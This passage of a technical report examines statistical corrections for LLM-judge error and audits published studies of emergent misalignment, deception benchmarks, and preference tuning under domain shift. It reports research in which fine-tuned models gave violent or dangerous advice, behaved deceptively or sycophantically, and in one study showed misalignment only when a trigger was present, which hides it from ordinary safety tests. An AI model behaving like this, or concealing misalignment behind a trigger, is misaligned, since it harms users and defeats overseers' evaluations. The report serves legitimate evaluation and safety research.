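| Rogan-Gladen with A's error rates, treated as exact | 76.5% | ±1.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen with B's error rates | 90.0% | ±9.3 |
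| Prediction-powered inference | 90.0% | ±5.0 |
| The 300 human labels alone | 90.0% | ±3.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 90.0% | ±3.2 |

The two narrowest intervals are around the wrong values. Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the valid methods, and averaging the human labels without using the judge would be better. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that people accepted 90% of the sample. It therefore works even when the calibration set contains extra bad responses, but it wastes information when the set is a random sample.

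Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds in general for large samples. When the calibration set and the scored responses come from the same population, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and its tuned version is at least as precise as either. The proof doesn't cover a change of domain, which they leave to future work.

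They also tested the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and 10% of the votes served as human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, so we can learn almost nothing from them about which model people prefer. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version.

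Even with tuning, the judges seem to have saved few human labels, if any. With 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, the usual formula gives an interval only 24 to 26 points wide from the human votes alone. The judges' J values were between 0.14 and 0.46.

Lee and colleagues calculated when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than a direct estimate from the same labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to exceed 0.71 even in the easiest case, when half the responses are acceptable. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

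### Shared calibration on real questions

Fiedler tested what happens when a team reuses its labels. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the existing model, with human-style labels already available, and Gemma 3 12B was the challenger. The answer key supplied labels for a third of the MMLU-Pro questions, and the methods estimated how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen on the rest.

Here are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points and with 95% intervals:

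| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

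In biology, shared calibration turned a true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33 points, with an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. The judge's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so the formula above gives −12.7 divided by 0.38, or about −33. A stronger judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave −21.8, which is still confidently in the wrong direction.

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but it required twice as much labelling and gave an interval more than 100 points wide. The interval was so wide because the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by the judge's J, which was only 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers.

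Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction right with the same number of labels as shared calibration, but it overshot by about 10 points. With the stronger judge, the estimate was +13.7, which overshot by nearly as much. The likely cause is the labelled sample. The widths of Fiedler's intervals imply that in the labelled third, Gemma was right about 81% of the time and Qwen about 67%, a lead of 14 points. When a judge is weak, the tuned method relies mostly on the labelled sample, so it reproduced the error in an unlucky sample. Doubling the number of labels to the full third narrowed the interval around roughly the same wrong value.

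#### How judge shift grows into a larger error

For a correction borrowed from an old domain, the error in the new domain's estimate is:

error = [θ(q1,new − q1,old) − (1 − θ)(q0,new − q0,old)] / J_old

The numerator is the judge part of the difference described in the opening section. Suppose 90% of responses are acceptable and the judge's sensitivity falls by 5 points. The raw score then falls by 4.5 points. A shared correction divides that drop by the original J, so the error is 5.3 points if J was 0.85 and 15 points if it was 0.30.

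The same 1/J growth occurs in prediction-powered inference when it has to use another model's labels and correct for the bias from differing true rates. Fiedler shows that the only λ that removes this bias is 1/J, which turns the method into Rogan-Gladen. In a simulation with a true difference of 5 points and a J of 0.3 for one model, shared calibration became worse than the raw scores as the gap between the two models' J values approached 0.3.

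#### Diagnostics that looked fine

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a shared correction. J should be high enough to give stable estimates, and the difference in J between the two models should be close to zero. In biology, the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), so the second check clearly failed.

In maths, the models were almost equally accurate, but shared calibration made Gemma look worse by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. This happened even though the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges. With Gemma 4 31B, the two values of J were 0.64 and 0.67.

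Checking sensitivity separately would have helped with Mistral as the judge. It passed 89% of Gemma's correct maths answers and 95% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The difference in J was more uncertain because J also includes specificity, which was estimated from far fewer answers. The sensitivity check would have been less clear with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, because the interval for the difference just included zero. Comparisons between nearly equal models are especially fragile, because a small error left after correction is enough to make one look better.

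#### Borrowing between subjects

Fiedler shared calibration between models within one subject. The published figures can also be used to test sharing it between subjects, which is closer to a cross-domain comparison. The last column below corrects Mistral's scores for Gemma using the error rates from maths.

| Subject | True accuracy | Judge's score | Corrected with maths error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
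| Maths | 73.8% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% | 52.5% |
| Engineering | 39.3% | 47.6% | −3.8% |
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% | 58.6% |

The borrowed correction moves the accuracy estimate for law closer to the true value, but moves the estimates for biology and engineering much further away. The engineering estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for an accuracy, so it at least shows that the borrowed error rates don't fit engineering. Software that rounds negative estimates up to zero would hide this warning.

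Using error rates measured in law doesn't solve the problem either. The judge's J in law was 0.14, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 1.9%, with an interval from 0% to 38%. The true accuracy was 33.4%. Tuned prediction-powered inference, using labels from law, gave a closer estimate of 37%.

### The transport audit

A team with a good calibration from one domain will not want to start again in every new one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether the old calibration still holds. Their method works with numerical scores:

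1. Collect judge scores and reference labels for a sample from the familiar setting.
2. Fit a curve that converts each judge score into the label it predicts. The curve can also take account of response length.
3. Apply the curve to the judge's scores in the new setting.
4. Label a small random sample from the new setting.
5. For each labelled response, subtract the predicted label from the actual one. The result is the residual.
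6. Test whether the average residual is zero.

If the old calibration's average error in the new setting is clearly different from zero, the calibration is biased there. Whoever runs the evaluation then either recalibrates with labels from that setting or makes no claim about the absolute score. Landesberg and Narayan call this check for bias a transport audit.

They tested it on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and they fitted the curve on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The calibration passed the audit for the same model with a different random seed or a different system prompt, and for a larger Llama model. It failed for a model told to give confusing, unhelpful answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reference labels for that model's answers averaged 0.31 below the predictions.

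This was a large, deliberate change in behaviour on the same prompts, so it shows that the audit can catch an obvious failure. It is weaker evidence that the audit would catch subtler shifts, such as those between medicine and law. The reference labels also came from GPT-5 rather than people. If GPT-5 and the judge made the same mistake in a new setting, the average residual could be zero and the calibration would pass the audit.

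A smaller test used code, with unit tests determining whether each program was correct. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the average residual was −0.065, so the calibrated scores were too high. The audit can therefore also detect self-preference, although it can't distinguish self-preference from other reasons a judge might overrate those programs.

A biased calibration can still rank models correctly if the differences between them are large enough. The paper gives the example of the unhelpful model, saying that bias did not change its place in the ranking because its corrected score of about 0.48 was still well below the others' 0.75. However, 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected score. If it were the score after subtracting 0.31, the original would have been 0.79, which would have put the worst model first, yet the paper reports high ranking accuracy with this model included.

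#### Numerical scores or pass/fail verdicts

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers, giving both the same labels. The calibrated scores had a typical error of 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for Rogan-Gladen's estimates. A numerical score preserves the difference between a confident verdict and a doubtful one, which is lost when a cut-off converts scores to pass or fail.

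The result reversed when the mix of labels in the calibration set changed. About half the test pairs favoured the first answer. The calibrated scores were 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration pairs did, and 14 points too high when 70% did. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. A team that builds its calibration set from hard or unusual cases should therefore be careful about fitting such a curve to it without weights.

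#### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends on the smallest bias that would matter, δ, and on the standard deviation of the residuals, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias with the usual 5% test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes about 280 labels. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels. With the same standard deviation, the smallest bias that 50 labels would reliably detect is about 0.12, and with 200 labels it is about 0.06.

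Pass/fail verdicts usually need more labels because their residuals vary more. In domain B, the residuals from domain A's Rogan-Gladen correction have a standard deviation of about 0.49. Around 105 labels would be enough to detect the 13.5-point error in the opening example, but detecting a 5-point error would take about 760.

A calibration can also pass an audit only because the audit is small. With 80 labels, an average residual of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about −0.03 to 0.11. The calibration passes because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a bias of 0.10. Whoever runs the evaluation should decide in advance how much bias the conclusion could tolerate, and accept the old calibration only if the whole interval is within that limit.

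An average residual of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. The calibration might overrate long answers and underrate short ones by the same total amount, and the average would then no longer be zero if the mix of lengths changed. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for low, medium and high scores, and for any subgroup that matters, which requires enough labels in each group.

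Comparing the judge's accuracy in the two domains can't replace this audit. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that the gap in accuracy isn't enough to show that a calibration has carried over. A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful models and still score them differently, as in the earlier safety example. Measuring accuracy in the new domain also requires labels from that domain, so the paper argues that any rule based on the gap should be compared with using those labels to fit a new calibration.

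Adding the average residual from the audit to the borrowed estimate gives a prediction-powered estimate for the new domain, with the old calibration in place of the raw judge. Landesberg and Narayan prefer a full recalibration after a failed audit, because this adjustment corrects only the average. But an evaluator comparing two average pass rates may need only the average. With 300 random labels in each of domains A and B, tuned prediction-powered inference would estimate a difference of zero, give or take about 4 points, which is enough to rule out the false drop of 11.5 points.

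### How many labels a judge can save

Every sound method needs labels from the new domain, so a judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number of labels needed. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its scores can reduce that number by more than half.

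A variance formula from Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, shows where a particular judge stands. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judge scores and an efficient correction, each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone:

- In domain A, the judge is right about 94.5% of the time and the model 90%. The limit doesn't apply, and ρ² is 0.56, so each label is worth about 2.3.
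- In domain B, the judge is right only 79% of the time. The limit applies, and ρ² is 0.12, so each label is worth about 1.1.

The saving therefore largely disappears in the domain where the judge has become unreliable. This is a particular problem when evaluating the strongest models, because there may be no judge that is clearly more accurate than the model being evaluated. A judge with a reference answer or a program that runs tests can still be more accurate than the model.

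When labels are very scarce, adding information about the judge can help. Shen and colleagues estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges suggested by the labelled data. On two sets of real data, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Making the estimates separately for responses on which the judge was more and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. The method reduces noise but adds a small bias, so its advantage fades as labels accumulate.

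Taking those ranges from an old domain would bring back the problem of shared calibration in a milder form, because the true error rates in the new domain could fall outside them. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

A team that evaluates many domains at once can use the group calibration method from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* to fit one correction to all of them. The paper's theory shows that a judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be biased within a group that the method can't identify from the text. Naming the group removes that source of error, so the evaluator should include each response's domain in the method's input.

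### Choosing a method

The choice of correction method depends mainly on which human labels are available. Whatever the method, the evaluator should report whether any calibration was shared and give sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, for each model and domain.

| Situation | What to do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels from the new domain | Report the raw score, and do not attribute a difference to the model | – |
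| A random sample of labels from the new domain | Use tuned prediction-powered inference | The sample represents the responses being scored |
| Labels from the new domain with extra bad responses | Use Rogan-Gladen with that domain's error rates, or weight the labels and use prediction-powered inference | For Rogan-Gladen, J is well above zero and selection depended only on the human label; for weighting, the chance of selecting each response is known |
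| An old calibration, and an audit that rules out any bias large enough to matter | Reuse the calibration, and include the audit's uncertainty in the interval | The model, judge and mix of responses have not changed since the audit |
| An old calibration that fails the audit | Recalibrate with labels from the new domain, or withhold the estimate | There are enough new labels for the precision required |
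| An audit too small to decide | Collect more labels, or treat the calibration as unproven | – |
| A judge with a very low J in the new domain | Rely on the human labels, and look for a better judge | The labelled sample is random and large enough on its own |
| Numerical scores and a representative set of labels | Calibrate the scores, and check the residuals in each domain | The new scores fall within the range covered by the labels |
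| Several domains, with labels in each | Fit one correction that names the domain as a group | No domain has only a handful of labels |

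## Auditing a claim that alignment does or does not generalize

A reader can apply many of these checks to a published claim without rerunning the experiment, because papers often report enough numbers to test their conclusions. This section audits claims about emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour spreads from a narrow training task, and about preference tuning, where good behaviour may fail to carry over to a new field.

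### How researchers score emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it about other things. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. Most later studies copy the original scoring method:

1. Fine-tune a model on a narrow dataset, such as insecure code or bad medical advice.
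2. Ask it open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as world leader, and sample many answers to each.
3. Have a judge model give each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence.
4. Count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

The coherence rule is meant to keep incoherent answers from being counted as malicious. The standard judging prompt is less neutral and may encourage false alarms, because it includes the evaluator's worry that the model "might be harmful for humans" and a request not to miss any harmful cases.

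The measured misalignment rate also depends on the choice of questions. The best-known results come from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Rescoring identical answers

The cleanest way to see the judge's influence is to score the same answers twice and change only the grading. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with answers from models fine-tuned on three datasets. They varied the judge, how they read its score, and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

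| Fine-tuning data | Judge | Score used | 30 not counted | 30 counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Single number | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini | Single number | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-5 mini | Single number | 8.02% | 12.87% |
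| Scatological themes | GPT-4o mini | Single number | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| Scatological themes | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 4.52% | 4.52% |
| Scatological themes | GPT-5 mini | Single number | 5.18% | 7.18% |

Changing the judge raised one rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. The legal rate moved by 15 points depending on how the threshold rule treated a score of exactly 30, because the judge tends to give round numbers and gave about 15% of the answers that score. Averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, avoids this problem because the result almost never lands exactly on the threshold. It does not correct for a judge that is too harsh or too lenient.

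The aesthetic model always scores worse than the scatological one, but the difference ranges from 0.6 to 5.7 points depending on the judge and the rule, so it is too unstable to build a theory on. The legal model's difference from the other two is more reliable, since its lowest rate is more than twice the highest rate of either.

Part of the small difference also comes from the coherence filter. Each of these two models gave 1,200 answers. The judge found 918 of the aesthetic model's answers coherent and 1,039 of the scatological model's. By the weighted scores, 54 and 47 of those were misaligned. That is 5.9% against 4.5% of the coherent answers, but 4.5% against 3.9% of all answers, so more than half of the difference disappears when all answers are counted. A model that gives more incoherent answers after fine-tuning can seem more misaligned because its rate is calculated from fewer answers.

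Gupta and colleagues recommend treating these rates as relative measures. This is sound advice for comparing their numbers with someone else's, but a relative comparison is reliable only if the judge makes errors at similar rates on both sets of answers. Odd remarks about manure, for example, may confuse a judge in ways that legal advice does not, which could make the error rates differ.

### Matched controls

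Harmful training data is only one of several possible causes of a high score after fine-tuning. The aesthetic and scatological datasets contained nothing harmful, yet the models fine-tuned on them scored 5.88% and 4.52%. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for a model trained on deliberately bad code. A rate of 4% or 5% is therefore poor evidence that bad code in particular corrupted a model. The scores for the harmless datasets also came from a judge, and some of the flagged answers may be false alarms.

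In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark with better controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones. The control models' behaviour barely changed, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effects.

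This does not contradict the 5% baselines. A matched control tests whether bad answers to ordinary questions do more damage than good answers to the same questions. Gupta and colleagues tested whether unusual data can do damage even when it isn't bad. A study needs both tests to attribute the damage to harmful content.

Controls also help with judge error. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of good answers from both the treated model and its control, subtracting one rate from the other removes those false alarms. The measured difference is still the real difference multiplied by the judge's J. The subtraction fails if fine-tuning changes the answers' style in a way that affects the judge, and bad advice may well differ from good advice in tone and length.

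As a second safeguard, EMERGE drops test items that fall in the training domain. Otherwise, a model trained on insecure code could score as broadly misaligned for writing malware on request, which is close to what it was trained to do.

Its scores take some care to read. Each one is the rise in a behaviour divided by the room left for it to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

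Gemma 4 31B has a deception shift of 0.425, compared with its average shift of 0.079. Because the untuned models already scored between 46% and 70% on deception, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of between 13 and 23 percentage points. The high starting rate also makes it unclear how much of what the judges counted as deception people would call deception. EMERGE's two judges were Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, and only one person labelled answers to check them. One of the tested models, Llama 3.3 70B, is closely related to the first judge.

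### When the questions change the result

Domingues and colleagues also scored all 104 fine-tuned models on the original eight questions, with the same judges and thresholds. Any disagreement between the two measures therefore comes mainly from their different questions. Their overall severity scores have a correlation of 0.84, so the rankings in the older studies are mostly informative.

Yet the two measures rank 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. The sycophancy dataset scored 0.17 on the eight questions and the finance dataset 0.18, but the sycophancy data caused a shift in EMERGE more than twice as large as the finance data did. Insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, averaged over the models, but caused a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

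This is a change of standard, so correcting for judge error would not remove it. The claim "Insecure code does not cause misalignment in these models" would be fair on one measure and false on the other. The comparison is also flawed, because the old measure gives the rate after fine-tuning, while EMERGE gives the change from before fine-tuning. Nobody ran the untuned models on the eight questions, so the change on the old measure is unknown.

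### Why low rates are fragile and large gaps are not

Few studies of emergent misalignment check the judge as thoroughly as *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight pieces of reckless advice into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, then asked unrelated questions. They presented the advice either as sample answers for the model to continue or as documents to consult. With risky financial advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the sample answers and 0.6% after the documents. With advice on extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%.

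Two people then labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which condition they came from, and a third settled the disagreements. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a kappa of 0.871 with the final labels. It flagged 85.1% of the misaligned answers and 1.1% of the others. The paper counts misaligned answers as positives, while this report counts them as negatives, so here the judge's specificity is 85.1% and its sensitivity is 98.9%.

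That is an excellent judge by the standards of the earlier sections. Here is what it would report at different true rates:

| Truly misaligned | Reported | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 56% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 26.3% | 3% |

When 1% of answers are truly misaligned, the judge flags 1.9%, and most of the answers it flags are fine. The judge's error rates are also uncertain, and the 95% interval for false alarms runs from 0% to 2.4%, so the judge could flag from about 0.9% to 3.2% of answers. If it wrongly flagged one more good answer in every hundred in a second domain, the measured rate of misalignment there would be 2.9% instead of 1.9%, with no change in the model. At a true rate of 30%, the same shift would add only 0.7 points to a measured rate of 26%.

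A quick test that needs no labels is to assume the model behaved identically in both conditions and calculate how much the judge's false-alarm rate would have to change to produce the whole difference in measured misalignment. When misalignment is rare, the required change is roughly equal to that difference. For Liu's finance result, the false-alarm rate would have to change by about 30 percentage points, while the judge's measured rate is 1.1%.

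In the published counts, all three of the judge's false alarms were among the 114 acceptable answers that followed sample answers, and none were among the 159 that followed documents. This hints at a judge shift between the conditions that would exaggerate the effect, but it could account for only about 2 points of a 30-point gap. The human labels confirm the gap more directly, at 31 points in finance and 25 in sports, compared with the judge's 27.5 and 26.

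Rescoring is also reassuring about the size of the gap. In an earlier run with a fixed set of financial advice, the rates were 40.0% and 0.0% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and 42.9% and 1.6% with GPT-5.5. The difference changed only from 40.0 to 41.3 percentage points, but the ratio went from infinite to about 27, which is a good reason never to describe an effect as a multiple when one of the rates is near zero.

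### An audit that did not carry over

Liu and colleagues also ran conditions the first audit had not covered, such as placing the reckless advice in the output of a software tool. One person labelled 80 answers from these conditions. All 14 that the judge had flagged were misaligned, but so were 20 that it had not flagged. The judge therefore missed more than half of the misaligned answers, compared with about one in seven in the first audit.

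The second sample deliberately included hard cases, so it cannot be used to estimate the judge's overall error rate, but it shows that the first calibration was no longer safe to use. When Gemini was told to continue the pattern in its history, the person found all 11 sampled answers misaligned, while the judge flagged two of them.

The paper calls the judge's rates conservative. That is right for the question of whether the effect exists, since the judge's misses made the effect look smaller, but it is less helpful for comparing models. If the judge misses more of Gemini's misaligned answers than of Grok's, the difference between their rates could be wrong in either direction, and the audit has only about 11 answers from each model.

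People and an automated judge can agree closely on labels that are wrong. DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour, reports 97.1% agreement between its judge and people. Gupta and colleagues read its 150 scenarios and found that in 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that would make an answer deceptive. In one, a client asks the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation to a tax auditor. The judge is told that no donation took place, but the model is not. A person who also knows about the fraud will agree with the judge that the model lied.

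### Misalignment hidden behind a trigger

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models on bad medical advice in which every prompt included a request to put the reply inside start and end tags. On the original eight questions, the models gave misaligned answers 0% to 1% of the time without that request and 12% to 23% of the time with it. If that holds, an ordinary safety test, which lacks the request, would detect almost none of the misalignment.

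The direction of the difference looks reliable. For judging errors alone to produce it, GPT-4o would have to wrongly flag at least one good answer in nine when the prompt mentions tags and almost none when it does not. The tags could affect the judge, but an effect that large would be surprising. Human labels for 50 answers from each condition would settle whether the tags affect it.

The paper's claim that the gap is "two orders of magnitude" is less well supported. For Gemma 3 12B, the rates are 1.0% and 12.2%, a ratio of 12, or about one order of magnitude. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% could produce all of the lower figure.

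The paper's comparison between domains needs the most caution. Without the trigger, models trained on risky financial advice were misaligned 6% to 16% of the time, and models trained on extreme sports 1% to 3%. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are spread throughout general knowledge and are harder to contain. But one of the eight questions asks for ways to make money fast. A finance model that gave reckless advice on that question alone would score 12.5%, without any misalignment outside its training domain. Every finance and sports rate is a multiple of 1.25 points, which suggests 80 answers per condition, not the 400 described. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with the money question by repeating their analysis on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Their finance gap was still 27 points.

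### Claims that misalignment does not spread

A null result needs the same scrutiny, because a weak judge makes real differences look small. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and measured the effect as the difference in average alignment scores. They conclude that only two of the 12 models show consistent emergent misalignment. The design is strong, with a control for every model, two training runs of each and 240 new prompts.

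The headline depends on where significance fell. A model counted as consistent if the effect was statistically significant in both runs. Here are two of the models, scored on a 10-point scale:

| Model | First run | Second run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | Partial |

Llama's average effect was larger than Qwen's. "Two of 12" is the number of models that passed a test twice, and the other ten did not necessarily stay aligned. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed moderately with a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 100 answers (kappa of 0.65). The two judges may share mistakes, and their agreement does not show how often the judge errs relative to human raters.

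The same caution applies to the remedy Schreiber and Goldstein recommend, which is to stop training early, at the last saved version with no significant loss of alignment. They report that this keeps 93% of the coding skill on average. But if the judge shrinks differences between versions, a slightly damaged version is more likely to pass. The result supports only the claim that no misalignment was detected at that point, so a team relying on it should collect more answers from that version and have people label some of them.

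EMERGE reports a more extreme null result. Fine-tuning barely changed Qwen3.8 27B on any behaviour, with an average shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues checked that the training had converged, but suggest that the method may have had little effect on this model because it altered the attention layers in only 16 of 64 blocks. Before crediting the model's alignment, a reader should check whether it learned the bad behaviour in the training domain itself, because otherwise there was nothing to generalize.

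### Counting directions instead of measuring levels

Another response to unreliable rates is to report only whether they rose or fell. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, does this for models with deliberately induced faults that were trained to answer consistently across samples or phrasings. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs, while sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174.

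The direction of a difference is more reliable than the measured level if the judge's error rates stay the same, since any judge better than chance preserves the sign of the difference. It is no more reliable if training changes how answers look to the judge. One method in this study trained the model on answers that began with a score the model had given itself. A judge that sees "Score: 5" at the top of an answer may well rate the answer higher, unless the evaluators remove the score first.

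Adding runs does not correct a shared judging error, because the error pushes every run the same way. Counting how many runs improved also leaves out how much they improved. In a comparison where models trained on their own answers, emergent misalignment fell in 80% of runs, by an average of 0.8 points. A tiny change in the judge could produce that drop. Two other methods cut emergent misalignment by about 17 points, which is much harder to attribute to the judge. Africa and Mani list judge error among their limitations, and it is probably a minor one for the 17-point results.

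### Preference tuning under domain shift

Preference tuning trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ask how well the result carries over to a new domain. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B in one domain and tested them in another, in three pairs:

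- summaries of Reddit posts, then of news articles
- answers to engineering questions, then to cooking questions
- safe replies about cybercrime, then about violence and physical harm.

For the first two pairs, GPT-5 nano compared each output with a human-written reference. The generalization gap is the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in the new one. The paper concludes that methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), specialise too much in the training domain. It also concludes that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model learns from scores on its own new answers, avoids this.

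The untuned model's scores change the picture. These are Llama's win rates on summaries:

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Almost all of DPO's gap between Reddit and news existed before any tuning. DPO raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so the improvement transferred well. GRPO did about as well on news, but its gap is small because it gained much less on Reddit. A reader who saw only the last column would pick GRPO for its generalization, even though the two models are about equal on news and DPO is far better on Reddit. Points near the top of the scale are harder to gain, so the 45- and 42-point gains are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still a poor measure of lost alignment.

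The starting gap of 29 points may have come from the model, the judge or the references. A win rate depends on the references the output is compared with, and the human summaries of news articles and Reddit posts come from different writers with different habits. If the news references are better, or closer to what GPT-5 nano tends to pick, every model will score lower on news.

The claim holds up better for OLMo, whose untuned gap was only 2.6 points. After supervised training on both domains and DPO on the Reddit preferences, it won 87.8% of the time on Reddit and 66.9% on news, so the gap grew by about 18 points. This is evidence of uneven gains, though it is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts.

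#### What the human check covered

Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with people on engineering and cooking questions, using 60 pairs of answers and three annotators in each domain. The judge's agreement with the annotators ranged from 62% to 80%, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.55. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, 69% on engineering and 77% on cooking.

With 60 pairs, each agreement figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and a comparison between the two domains by about 16. The check would detect a collapse in the judge's accuracy but not a moderate judge shift. The annotators also needed no knowledge of engineering or cooking. The study included no such check for the summaries, which produced the largest gaps and most of the paper's conclusions, or for the safety scores, which came from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

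A noisy judge is a particular problem for the paper's finding that helpfulness is "largely invariant" between engineering and cooking. If one annotator's choices were the truth, the judge's agreement of about 71% with that annotator would mean a J of roughly 0.4, and a real gap of 8 points would appear as about 3. This overstates the shrinkage, since some of the disagreement is the annotators' own noise, but small observed gaps from such a judge are still weak evidence that the real gaps are small.

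Karouzos and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that it assessed cooking answers as a culinary expert and marked down engineering jargon. The win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of a DPO model whose first training stage had included cooking answers rose from 58.8% to 60.9%. This reversed the models' ranking, so whether cooking data helped depends on the judge's instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the near-zero gaps partly reflect an insensitive judge. They did not rescore the engineering answers to a matching expert standard, so the corrected gap is unknown.

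#### Safety training that had little to transfer

On safety, the paper states that refusing cybercrime requests does not transfer to requests about violence. After supervised training on the cybercrime data, the models' replies to violent requests were safe only 39% to 42% of the time. But their safety scores on cybercrime were also low, at most about 46%. The training had not produced reliable refusal in its own domain, so the test provides little evidence about whether refusal transfers.

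OLMo also began with a score 12 points higher on violence than on cybercrime, and the gap stayed within a point of that in all four versions trained with another method, PPO. A moderation classifier may detect violent content and hacking instructions at different rates, and human labels from both categories would show how much of the 12-point gap comes from the classifier.

Some comparisons in the paper avoid the problem of unlike domains. On the same news articles, Llama's summaries beat the same references 36.1% of the time after training on Reddit summaries and 83.4% after training on news summaries written by a larger model. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole 47-point difference. It is less clear how much better people would find those summaries. About 10% of them followed a template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones, and the judge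 did not seem to penalize it.

### A checklist for auditing a claim

The early steps need only the published numbers, and if a claim fails one of them, the later steps may not be worth the effort. They apply equally to research papers and to the system cards that developers publish with new models.

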